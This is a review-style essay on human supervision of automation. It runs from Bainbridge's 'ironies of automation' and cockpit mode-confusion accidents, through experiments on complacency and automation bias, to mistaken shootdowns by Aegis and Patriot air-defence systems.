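Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why the usual way of automating leads to such problems. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, drew mainly on industrial plants. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These usually include watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

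Taking over requires practice, which the operator no longer gets. A practised operator can bring a process to a new setting smoothly, but one who is out of practice makes it swing above and below the target, and then cannot tell whether the fault or their own corrections caused the swings. Operators also tend to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. Their knowledge of the process also fades with disuse. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire the same skill.

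The operator also lacks context. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act before getting that feel.

The operator is also unlikely to be watching closely when the failure comes. Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone must notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If engineers installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person, the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

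Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators intervene so rarely.

### Her remedies, and the later evidence

Much of Bainbridge's paper is about solutions, which depend on how quickly a failure develops. If a plant can stop safely and cheaply, it should shut itself down. If a failure becomes dangerous within seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant. For somewhat slower failures, operators can gain time with responses they have practised repeatedly in a realistic simulator.

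To preserve skill, Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short part of every shift, or use a simulator where that is impractical. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, training should teach general strategies. Bainbridge found it ironic that employers train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the point to the whole discipline of human factors. The discipline tends to treat variation in human performance as a liability, although few of its own solutions would work without that variation.

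Other proposals concern the machine, which should fail obviously and report unusual changes in what it controls, because an automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it. Operators should not have to switch between displays to find out that something is abnormal elsewhere, which is how the coastguard operator missed the fuel discrepancy. Where a person must check the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should work by a method and at a speed that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. Bainbridge also wanted operators to know which tasks the computer was handling, and warned that its help can make performance worse. This happened in one study because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's as well.

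Later experiments support the claim about lost context. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment in which thirty people performed a simulated control task at various levels of automation. People performed best when the computer carried out the actions, as long as it worked. When it failed, they recovered less well than people who had been carrying out the actions themselves.

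The evidence on lost skill is more mixed. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their instrument scanning and hand-flying were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising an instrument failure. Bainbridge had predicted the loss of both manual and mental skills, and the loss of mental skills now looks more serious.

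Bainbridge overstated the limits of human monitoring, because Mackworth's volunteers still caught most of the signals late in their watch. Her claim about training is harder to test directly, because an airline that cuts practice on a very reliable aircraft may go years before a crew needs the missing skill.

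## The 1990s: computerised cockpits and the measurement of over-reliance

By 1990 many airliners had a *flight management system*, a computer that could follow a route from take-off to landing once the pilots had typed it in. Screens replaced most of the dials, so pilots called these flight decks glass cockpits. The computer flew the aircraft precisely and saved fuel, but crews had to keep track of what the computer was set to do as well as what the aircraft was doing.

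The effect of a number the pilot enters depends on the computer's *mode*, since the computer may hold a speed in one mode and a rate of descent in another. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, counted at least five ways to change altitude with one such system. Older equipment changed mode only when someone operated it. Newer systems could also change mode by themselves, for example on reaching a target altitude or to keep the aircraft within safe limits.

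On the night of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 was approaching Strasbourg, and the captain had briefed a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The autopilot panel showed two descent modes in the same small window, where they could look alike. In one mode, "-3.3" meant a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, and in the other, "-33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet a minute, four times as fast as it should have, and hit a mountain about 45 seconds later, killing 87 of the 96 people aboard. The FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, an account in its library of accident lessons, reports that investigators thought a mix-up between the modes highly probable but could not prove it. The French Commission of Investigation noted that the crew also missed the steep nose-down attitude and the rising speed. Later displays show the vertical speed in full, as "-3300".

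### One hundred seconds at Nagoya

On 26 April 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300 from Taipei was flying the approach to Nagoya, Japan, by hand. At about 1,070 feet, the first officer accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which commands the automatic systems to abandon the landing and climb. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) notes that this lever sits just below the thrust lever's knob and moves in the same direction as fingers closing around the knob.

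The crew still wanted to land, so the first officer pushed the control wheel forward to descend. This moved the elevators, hinged flaps on the tail that raise or lower the nose, in the nose-down direction. The autopilots were commanding a climb, so they tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the surface to which the elevators are attached, in the nose-up direction. The stabiliser has about three times the area of the elevators.

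| Seconds after the slip | What the crew did | What the automatic systems did | What the crew could see or hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Triggered the lever by accident | Went into go-around mode and added thrust | GO AROUND on the mode display |
| 13 | Switched on both autopilots while the first officer kept pushing | Began tilting the stabiliser nose-up | GO AROUND, with the stabiliser's position shown only on the centre pedestal |
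| 25 and 40 | The captain twice pointed out the go-around mode | Stayed in go-around mode | No warning about the stabiliser |
| 44 | The first officer disconnected the autopilots | Left the stabiliser almost fully nose-up | The disconnection tone |
| 52 | The first officer pushed a little less hard | Applied full thrust to prevent a stall | A symbol showing that the throttles had latched |
| 58 | The captain took over and pushed fully forward | Had already raised thrust to its maximum | The nose still rising |
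| 66 | The captain gave up the landing and added thrust | Gave no protection against the climb that followed | A stall warning 14 seconds later |
| 100 | | | The aircraft hit the ground |

The A300's engines hang below its wings, so extra thrust pushes the nose up. The automatic stall protection added thrust, which made a stall more likely. The nose rose to more than 50 degrees above the horizon, the aircraft stalled at about 1,700 feet, and 264 of the 271 people aboard died.

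At Nagoya the display was correct and the captain read it aloud, so this was not a simple case of mode confusion. The crew apparently did not understand how to leave the mode, or what would happen if they pushed against it. Selecting the landing mode did not cancel the go-around. To do that, the pilots would have had to choose a different mode for direction and another for height. The first officer also tried the switch that normally adjusts the stabiliser, but it does not work while an autopilot is engaged.

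The commission could not establish which pilot had switched on the autopilots, or why. It suggested three reasons why the captain kept telling the first officer to push. The captain may not have known the autopilots were on, may have thought the first officer had cancelled the go-around, or may have expected to overpower the autopilots, as pilots could on the Boeing 747s the captain had flown before.

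The FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R* describes a similar struggle in 1985 and another in 1989, when a captain approaching Helsinki accidentally triggered the same lever. Both crews recovered. In June 1993 Airbus offered airlines a software change for go-around mode. Above 400 feet, it would disconnect the autopilot if a pilot pushed or pulled the controls with more than 15 kilograms of force. Airbus classified the change as "recommended", and China Airlines postponed it until the aircraft's next suitable maintenance. The *Causes* chapter of the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's report lists this delay among twelve factors, along with the position of the lever, an unclear manual, the missing stabiliser warning and poor coordination between the pilots. In 1994 the FAA began a study of cockpit automation, which eventually contributed to a certification rule on designing for pilots' errors.

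### Who has the final say

On the A300, a hard push on the controls already disconnected the autopilot in every mode except landing and go-around. In those two modes, pilots could overpower the autopilot's control of the elevators, but it kept control of the stabiliser. Airbus intended the elevator override as protection against a malfunctioning autopilot. After the Nagoya crash, the NTSB wanted a specified force on the controls to disconnect the autopilot in any mode and at any height.

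Newer aircraft raised the same problem even with the autopilot off. In a *fly-by-wire* aircraft, a computer interprets the pilot's movements and sends commands to the wings and tail. On the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, the computers normally prevent the aircraft from banking beyond 67 degrees, exceeding 2.5 times the force of gravity or holding an angle that would stall the wings, however hard the pilot pulls or turns. On the Boeing 777, which followed in 1995, the controls become heavier near the limits, but a pilot who uses enough force can exceed them.

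With fixed limits, a pilot who suddenly sees a hillside can pull all the way back without judging how much force the wings can bear. Those who would give the pilot the final say argue that engineers cannot foresee every emergency. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific, and its crew pulled out at roughly five times the force of gravity. The tail was badly damaged, but everyone survived. A computer that held them to half that force might have prevented the recovery, but it might also have prevented the roll that started the dive.

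The two companies also differed in what pilots could see and feel. Boeing linked its two control columns and moved the thrust levers when the computer changed the engines' power. Airbus gave each pilot a small sidestick that did not move with the other pilot's, and its thrust levers stayed still. Sarter and Woods regarded moving thrust levers and engine noise as useful clues to what the automation was doing. But they studied a Boeing aircraft, and its pilots also lost track of modes.

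### What pilots did not know about their own aircraft

Sarter and Woods used the term *automation surprises* for moments when the system does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they expected. They first collected examples from airline pilots and training sessions. They then had 20 pilots fly a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen of the pilots averaged about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits, and six were finishing their conversion training. An instructor played the other pilot and the air traffic controller.

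Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had trouble with routine work such as changing the route. Unusual situations were much harder. Before take-off, the researchers asked the pilots how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, a pilot must disconnect the automatic throttle system as well as pull the throttles back, or the system will push them forward again. Sixteen pilots left out the disconnection. When asked about it directly, three of them realised their mistake and two were unsure, saying that they would hold the throttles back "just in case". One of the four who answered correctly thought that disconnecting the system was standard procedure and did not know why it was necessary.

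Near the end of the flight, the researchers asked the pilots how to leave the approach mode once it had locked on to the runway's guidance signals. Three pilots knew all three methods, and seven knew none. The simulator then lost the signal that guides the descent. Some pilots took several minutes to notice that the guidance had disappeared from the display, although they were looking straight at it.

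Experience helped with some of these problems. Five of the six trainees entered a new target at least once without engaging a mode that would use it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Results from 20 volunteers cannot show how often such mistakes happen in airline service, and many of the questions tested what pilots could explain rather than what they would do. However, the researchers asked these questions when the workload was low, and the pilots would probably have done worse in a hurry.

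An indirect change of mode preceded a crash at Bangalore in 1990. A pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. The selection also put the aircraft into a mode that held its speed by descending with the engines idling, which would not have happened if the pilot had made it a little earlier. According to Sarter and Woods, the crew discovered the change only ten seconds before impact.

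Sarter and Woods concluded that pilots need to be able to predict the next mode change, because nobody can watch every indicator all the time. Training had mostly taught step-by-step recipes, which worked until something unusual happened. They wanted airlines to also teach how the parts of the system fitted together, and designers to make mode changes more obvious. More than thirty years later, Barshi still describes aviation as struggling with the supervisory role.

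### Testing whether people stop checking

Accident investigators often suspected that a crew had relied too much on a machine, but a missed warning looks more obvious after a crash. Experiments could instead compare people doing the same job with different machines.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave volunteers three tasks at once. The volunteers kept a moving target centred and managed fuel tanks by hand, while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. They also had to catch any faults the system missed. For one group, the system corrected a constant share of faults, either seven in eight or nine in sixteen. For the other, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes.

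After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system detected about a third of its failures, compared with about four-fifths in the other group. When the gauges were the volunteers' only task, they detected failures very well and the pattern of reliability made no difference. This was a different problem from the one Mackworth had found in wartime, when volunteers missed signals even with nothing else to do. People with several tasks seem to have moved their attention away from the one the machine was apparently handling.

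The psychologist Neville Moray later objected that missed failures alone do not prove complacency, because it can be sensible to check a reliable gauge only occasionally, and anyone who does so will miss some failures. To show complacency, a researcher would have to work out how often the person ought to look and then show that they looked less often than that. The system in the experiment was also far less reliable than aircraft equipment; even the better version missed one fault in eight.

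In 1998 Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues reported a study of automation bias in 25 airline pilots. The pilots flew a simulator in which some automatic functions failed without an alert, and they missed about 55 per cent of these failures, although other instruments revealed them. Later in the flight, a false message warned of an engine fire while the engine's instruments showed normal readings. Every pilot who received the message shut the engine down, and many later remembered supporting signs that had not been there.

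A study of 80 students the following year added a comparison group without an automatic adviser. Students with the adviser missed 41 per cent of the problems it failed to mention, while those who worked only from the gauges missed 3 per cent. When the adviser gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges were always right and they had been told so. The errors were similar to those of airline pilots, although the participants were students doing a simple task.

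Skitka and Mosier tested whether a second crew member would catch what the first one missed, and found that pairs of students made as many omission and commission errors as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omissions, perhaps because a wrong instruction at least gives a person something to question. A later study with professional crews also found no clear benefit from the second person. Both pilots can wait for the same alert, so the second pilot is an independent check only if he or she has a separate source to watch.

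Other experiments looked at what happens when people do notice the failure and must take over. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people choose driving routes under five arrangements, from no help to a computer adviser that made the decision alone. The adviser then stopped working. People who had used full automation took longer to make their next decision than people who had been deciding for themselves, although their choices were not clearly worse. Before the failure they had perceived the basic facts about as well as the others, but had understood less of what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to passive processing, in which people have the information in front of them but no reason to work out its implications. Bainbridge had partly blamed months without practice, but that cannot explain the slow takeover here, because the participants had little time to lose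 any skill.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley brought this research together in *Humans and Automation*. They defined *use* as a person's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on automation too much, as people did in the experiments on complacency and bias. *Disuse* is neglecting automation that would help, often because of false alarms. *Abuse* happens when designers and managers automate a function without properly considering how it will affect human performance, leaving the operator with whatever work remains. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

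The Air Inter aircraft that crashed near Strasbourg had no terrain warning device, an example of disuse by an airline. French tests in the 1970s had produced so many false alarms that France did not make the equipment compulsory, and Air Inter chose not to fit it. By the time of the crash, the airline had begun buying improved versions but had not yet put any in its A320s. The United States had required the device, and accidents there in which crews flew a working airliner into the ground had fallen from an average of 2.8 a year to none in 1975 and two in each of the next two years.

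Even a good detector gives many false alarms when the danger is rare. Suppose one approach in 10,000 is dangerous, and a device detects 99 per cent of those but gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of safe ones. In a million approaches it will give 99 true alarms and almost 10,000 false ones, or about a hundred for each true one. A pilot who has heard dozens of false alarms has some reason to doubt the next alarm. Parasuraman and Riley argued that designers often overlook the rarity of the danger when they set an alarm's sensitivity.

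### Four stages of automation

In 2000 Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a model that describes which part of a job a machine does. Sheridan's earlier ten-level scale had mostly described who makes and carries out a decision. The new model divides the work into four stages, each of which can be automated to a low or high level. The table applies it to a damaged engine.

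| Stage | What the machine takes over | Low level | High level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Gathering and filtering data | Shows every engine reading | Shows only the abnormal ones |
| Information analysis | Combining data into an assessment | Plots the trend in vibration | Diagnoses a failing bearing |
| Decision and action selection | Choosing what to do | Lists possible responses | Decides to shut the engine down |
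| Action implementation | Carrying out the choice | Leaves the pilot to cut the fuel | Cuts the fuel itself |

An aircraft could diagnose the bearing automatically and leave the decision to the crew, or the crew could diagnose it and have the aircraft perform the shutdown. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed that designers judge each combination first by its effect on people, including their workload, awareness, complacency and skill, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. They accepted heavy automation for gathering and analysing information, but recommended a lower level for decisions with serious consequences, so that a person would still have to think about the choice.

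### The dispute over the cost of high automation

These experiments suggest that more automation improves ordinary work but makes the automation's failures worse. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The degree of automation ("DOA") rises when a machine takes on later stages of a job or more of the work within a stage.

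Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies, led by Linda Onnasch. For each study, Onnasch and her colleagues ranked the versions of a system from least to most automated and calculated how closely performance followed that order. The measure runs from 1, if performance improved at every step, to −1, if it worsened at every step. The average was 0.51 in normal operation and −0.34 when the automation failed and people took over the main task. Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased, with an average of −0.29. Workload fell too, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance.

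The harm was most likely to appear when a machine went from analysing information to choosing an action. This supports the advice in the four-stage model to be cautious about automating decisions. But the result for failures came from only nine of the studies. Performance worsened in five of them and stayed the same or improved in the other four. Most of the research also used simple laboratory tasks, often without professional operators.

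Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the effect among experienced operators in a full-scale nuclear control-room simulator. Crews tested a pressure relief system using computerised procedures, which ranged from manual operation through three increasing degrees of automation. In some tests a valve failed to close. Crews with more automation handled the failure no worse than the others and scored better on a measure of situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers" of complex systems.

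Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had tested the wrong kind of failure, because the valve was part of the plant and the computerised procedures kept working throughout. Reliable automation might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, but this does not show how the crew would manage if the automation skipped a step or gave a wrong one. The objection is serious because the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself.

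They also doubted the measure of awareness, which asked operators how important various readings were. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not test the other half of the trade-off. With only eight crews in each condition, it could easily have missed a real difference. The operators' own ratings suggested that higher automation left them more out of the loop, but Jamieson and Skraaning had given those ratings little weight because the crews' measured performance did not change.

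Their doubts rested on more than one experiment. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) list control-room simulator studies going back to 1997. In a separate exchange with another critic, they explain that twenty years of such work had led them to prefer building and testing prototypes to using models "of questionable predictive value". In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues also found results favouring high automation in a complex control task. Workload fell as automation increased, in both normal running and disruption, and performance varied least between people at the highest level. Wickens's main objection applies here too, though, because a disruption to the operation is not a failure of the automation.

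Skraaning and Jamieson later questioned what experimenters mean by an automation failure, using several airline accidents to show how complicated such failures are in practice. Nagoya supports their point, because no part of the autopilot broke and it did what its designers had programmed it to do in go-around mode. Experiments test something simpler when an adviser suddenly stops working, as in Endsley and Kiris's study, or when a valve sticks while the computer works perfectly. A closer test would put experienced crews in a realistic simulator with automation that still appears to work but is pursuing the wrong goal, and would measure their performance before and after it goes wrong.

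## Air defence: automatic missile systems and mistaken shootdowns, 1988 to 2026

In combat, air-defence crews have trusted equipment that seemed to work but displayed false information, and have misread displays that were correct. They may have only a minute to discover the mistake. The best-documented cases involve two American systems, the Navy's Aegis, which equips cruisers and destroyers, and the Army's Patriot, which fires from launchers on land. Both use radar to find aircraft and missiles, follow each object as a numbered *track*, and guide interceptor missiles to their targets. Both can also fire without human input, in which case the crew is "on the loop" and can only halt an engagement.

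Radar shows where an object is and how fast it is moving, but not whose it is. Crews therefore depend heavily on *identification friend or foe* (IFF), equipment that sends a radio query and receives a coded reply from friendly aircraft. A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the aircraft's transmitter or the crew's receiver may have failed.

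### Five minutes aboard the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai. It came from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with Iranian fighters, and flew towards the ship. The captain, Will Rogers, had less than five minutes to decide how to respond while also directing the gun battle and two other warships. One of the cruiser's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had tilted the ship sharply. The Vincennes fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

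Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the evidence in an endorsement attached to Fogarty's *Formal investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The table lists the main clues.

| Clue | How it looked aboard the ship | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | A military code, which suggested an F-14 fighter | The airliner was not sending that code, and the equipment may have picked up another aircraft near the airfield |
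| Height | Falling | Rising, and above 13,000 feet when the ship fired |
| Route | Three or four miles off the centre of the air corridor, which the captain thought unusual | Still inside the corridor, which was 20 miles wide |
| Departure time | Matched no scheduled flight | The flight was 27 minutes late |
| Radio warnings | No answer | According to Crowe, the airliner's crew were not monitoring the distress frequency |

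The IFF error probably arose because the equipment's range setting did not follow the aircraft. An operator had set it to the distance of the airfield and would have had to adjust it by hand as the aircraft flew away.

Aegis measured the aircraft's altitude correctly. The sailor who reported the altitude to the captain also gave it correctly until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, then wrongly began reporting that it was descending. Three others also thought it was descending, though perhaps only because they had heard the first report. Twenty to 30 seconds after that report, the captain decided to fire. One officer had suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner, but nobody else in the control room questioned its identification as an F-14.

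Crowe judged that neither the label nor the false descent had decided the outcome, because without them the captain would still have faced an unidentified aircraft that had left a military airfield, was heading for the ship and would not answer. Crowe was a senior naval officer judging a naval crew, and his own first account had been wrong. *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that he had announced that the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside the corridor.

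Investigators never settled why the crew saw a descent. Ding's *Machine Failing* gives two possible explanations. A sailor may have mistaken the shrinking distance to the aircraft for its altitude. Or Aegis may have automatically given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who looked up the old number would then have seen an aircraft descending.

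### What the Navy learned about decisions under stress

Crowe recommended more "human engineering" of the Aegis displays, including a way to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Defense Secretary promised psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

In 1990 the Navy also began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS, which ran for most of the decade. Its researchers interviewed officers about real encounters with unknown aircraft and found that experienced officers rarely compared possible responses. These officers put most of their effort into working out what was happening, usually by recognising a familiar pattern, and their response followed from that. An officer who recognised the wrong pattern could therefore carry out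 the wrong response competently.

The programme's laboratory in San Diego built a prototype display for a ship's captain and the officer who directs its weapons. It plotted each aircraft's past altitudes as a line, so users could see whether the aircraft was climbing without having to remember earlier numbers. A panel listed the evidence that an aircraft was a threat beside the evidence that it was not. In simulated battles, officers who used the display asked fewer questions about information the ship already had.

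Other TADMUS researchers taught crew members to pass on important information before anyone asked for it, and taught leaders to give short, regular summaries of the situation. Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty reported in 1999 that naval teams trained this way outperformed a comparison group in simulated stressful missions. The programme also developed a debriefing method in which crews review how they exchanged information, communicated, backed one another up and led. The Navy adopted this method for training aboard ships. Like the trials of crew resource management, these experiments measured performance in simulators, so they cannot show whether the training has prevented a shootdown.

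### Two Patriot mistakes in 2003

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, recalls that crews were told not to use this mode when Patriot entered service in the 1980s. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to it because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step. The Army regarded the results as a success and continued to rely on the automatic mode.

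On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was probably not working, so it sent no friendly reply. The crew of the battery believed a missile was coming for them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both airmen. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) summarises the British inquiry, which found that the battery's crew lacked the communications equipment to get a wider picture of the airspace. Nobody expected anti-radiation missiles in the area, and a short pause might have given the computer time to correct its classification.

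Commanders then kept the launchers on standby so that somebody would check again before a battery fired. About a week later, interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for its target with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot.

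The second look failed because it depended on a setting that the officer either did not know about or forgot. An Army board recommended a reprimand for not aborting the missile in flight, but Hawley considered that judgment hindsight. The Air Force then withdrew Patriot's authority to fire without permission, even in self-defence. This largely ended Patriot's role in the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to obtain permission, though no more of them came.

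### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot had faced nine missile attacks. Suppose that the system detects every missile and misreads only one friendly aircraft in 1,000 as a missile. It will then give 9 true alarms and 41 false ones, so the share of alarms that are real is:

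9 ÷ (9 + 41) = 18 per cent

A machine that classifies 99.9 per cent of aircraft correctly is therefore wrong in 41 of its 50 alarms. For even half its alarms to be real, it could misclassify at most about one aircraft in 4,600. The error rate of one in 1,000 is only illustrative, because many aircraft never flew near a Patriot and others passed several. But the actual results show the same effect. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, but by Hawley's count those were two of only 11 engagements.

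A second check helps a great deal if it works. Suppose 95 per cent of friendly aircraft reply to IFF and enemy missiles never do. Checking the 50 alarms would clear all but about two of the friendly aircraft, and a track that did not reply would then have an 81 per cent chance of being a missile. If the IFF receiver has failed, it picks up no replies from any track, and the chance is still 18 per cent. A crew unaware of the failure would think a missile more than four times as likely as it is.

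Even at these odds, a crew may be right to fire. A Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a Scud missile in 1991, and 28 American soldiers died in their barracks. If each of the 41 false alarms is a jet with two people aboard, firing at all 50 alarms would kill 82 friendly airmen and stop nine missiles. On this simple count, firing saves lives only if each missile would otherwise kill more than nine people on average. A crew could therefore reasonably fire on weaker evidence when defending a crowded barracks than when defending an empty runway.

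### The Gettysburg's silent equipment

The cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. On 21 December 2024, the carrier launched its first strikes on the Houthis in Yemen, who replied with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the Gettysburg's crew had expected. The ships defended themselves for several hours. By late evening, according to Marine Corps Times, observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, although several were still in the air.

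Link 16 and IFF should have corrected that belief. Link 16, a data network through which aircraft report their positions, had been unreliable for weeks and had failed for about three hours that evening. IFF had averaged eleven faults a day in the previous week, and Shukla counts five failures and resets in the last five hours. The ship did not report those five to its superiors. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the sailors on watch did not know that IFF was failing either. Like the crew in the calculation above, they treated the lack of a signal from broken equipment as information about the aircraft.

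The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land. At 23:23 GMT it detected two approaching objects. They were F/A-18s on their way to land on the carrier, but the display labelled them "unknown" and the crew took them for cruise missiles. According to Shukla's chronology, the captain fired at the first about a minute later and at the second some 40 seconds after that. Marine Corps Times puts both shots a minute or two later than Shukla does.

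The crew of the first jet watched the missile rise and assumed it was meant for a drone until it turned towards them. They ejected, and rescuers picked them up. The second crew accelerated, and the missile fired at them passed one or two aircraft lengths behind after its motor had burned out. The cruiser tracked a third friendly jet but did not fire. By then somebody had called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer monitoring the battle for the strike group had the authority to overrule the captain but did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

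The Navy released its findings in December 2025. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigators' conclusion that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. The first jet had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers, so people on the carrier knew what it was. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser among the causes, meaning that nobody challenged the mistake firmly enough. The TADMUS programme had tried to train crews to provide this kind of backup more than twenty years earlier.

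Investigators called the Gettysburg captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", and the Navy had removed him from command in January 2025. In 1988 Crowe had found that Rogers acted reasonably, although Rogers's mistake killed 290 people and the Gettysburg captain's killed nobody. The findings may differ partly because Rogers had no working source that identified the airliner, while the Gettysburg's captain could have learned that his own sources were failing.

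Friendly fire also destroyed aircraft in the 2026 Iran war, but there are no published findings on the causes, so those losses cannot help test the explanations that follow.

### Was the problem too much trust?

Hawley blames the Patriot shootdowns on uncritical trust in the system and inadequate training. After the 1991 war, the Army trained crews less and staffed them with less experienced people. Training consisted largely of drills with a known answer, so crews learned to react quickly but got little practice in questioning the computer. Hawley had warned about this in an unpublished paper in 1992, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. He argues that if a crew cannot judge the computer's recommendations, the system is fully automatic in practice, whatever mode it is set to.

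This explains the Tornado shootdown well, but it explains the F/A-18 shootdown less well, because commanders had by then stopped trusting Patriot and so had put its launchers on standby. Like the crew at Nagoya, the officer lacked a working knowledge of the modes. Being more suspicious of the computer would not have supplied that knowledge, though more training might have.

The Vincennes is a poor example of a crew trusting machines too much, because its crew acted on one another's spoken reports when the computer had the correct altitude. The Gettysburg is a better one. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators found crew members had relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. When their equipment showed no friendly aircraft, they assumed none was there, whereas a Patriot crew accepted a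 computer's recommendation to shoot. Pilots in the cockpit experiments made a similar mistake when they missed failures that triggered no alert.

The Gettysburg had also trained little with the rest of the strike group. It had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, according to TWZ, and had not helped plan that day's attack. Even a crew that is expert in its own equipment may not know which aircraft another ship has in the air.

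Hawley doubts that training alone can solve the problem. After 2003 the Army taught Patriot crews to question the computer's identifications and added checks before firing, but did not make the courses much longer. The same kinds of mistake still occurred in later tests, especially when events did not follow the script. Hawley still accepts that automatic firing is necessary against a large missile salvo, because people approving each shot would be overwhelmed.

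### The Army and Navy compared

Kahn and colleagues compare how the Army used Patriot and the Navy used Aegis, a similar system. In 2002 the Army's official guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy assigned several sailors to identify each aircraft, even when Aegis could do it automatically, and taught them that parts of the system were prone to fail. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army's rules favoured the machine's decisions while the Navy's favoured people's, and that neither approach prevented mistakes.

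Some details weaken this contrast. Kahn and colleagues note that Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, so a person had confirmed the wrong target. They also write that Aegis identified Flight 655 as a civilian aircraft and the crew failed to recognise this. But Crowe stated in his endorsement that Aegis was never advertised as able to identify an aircraft's type, which remained a matter for human judgement. The Vincennes crew misread a correct altitude, but they had no correct identification to overrule.

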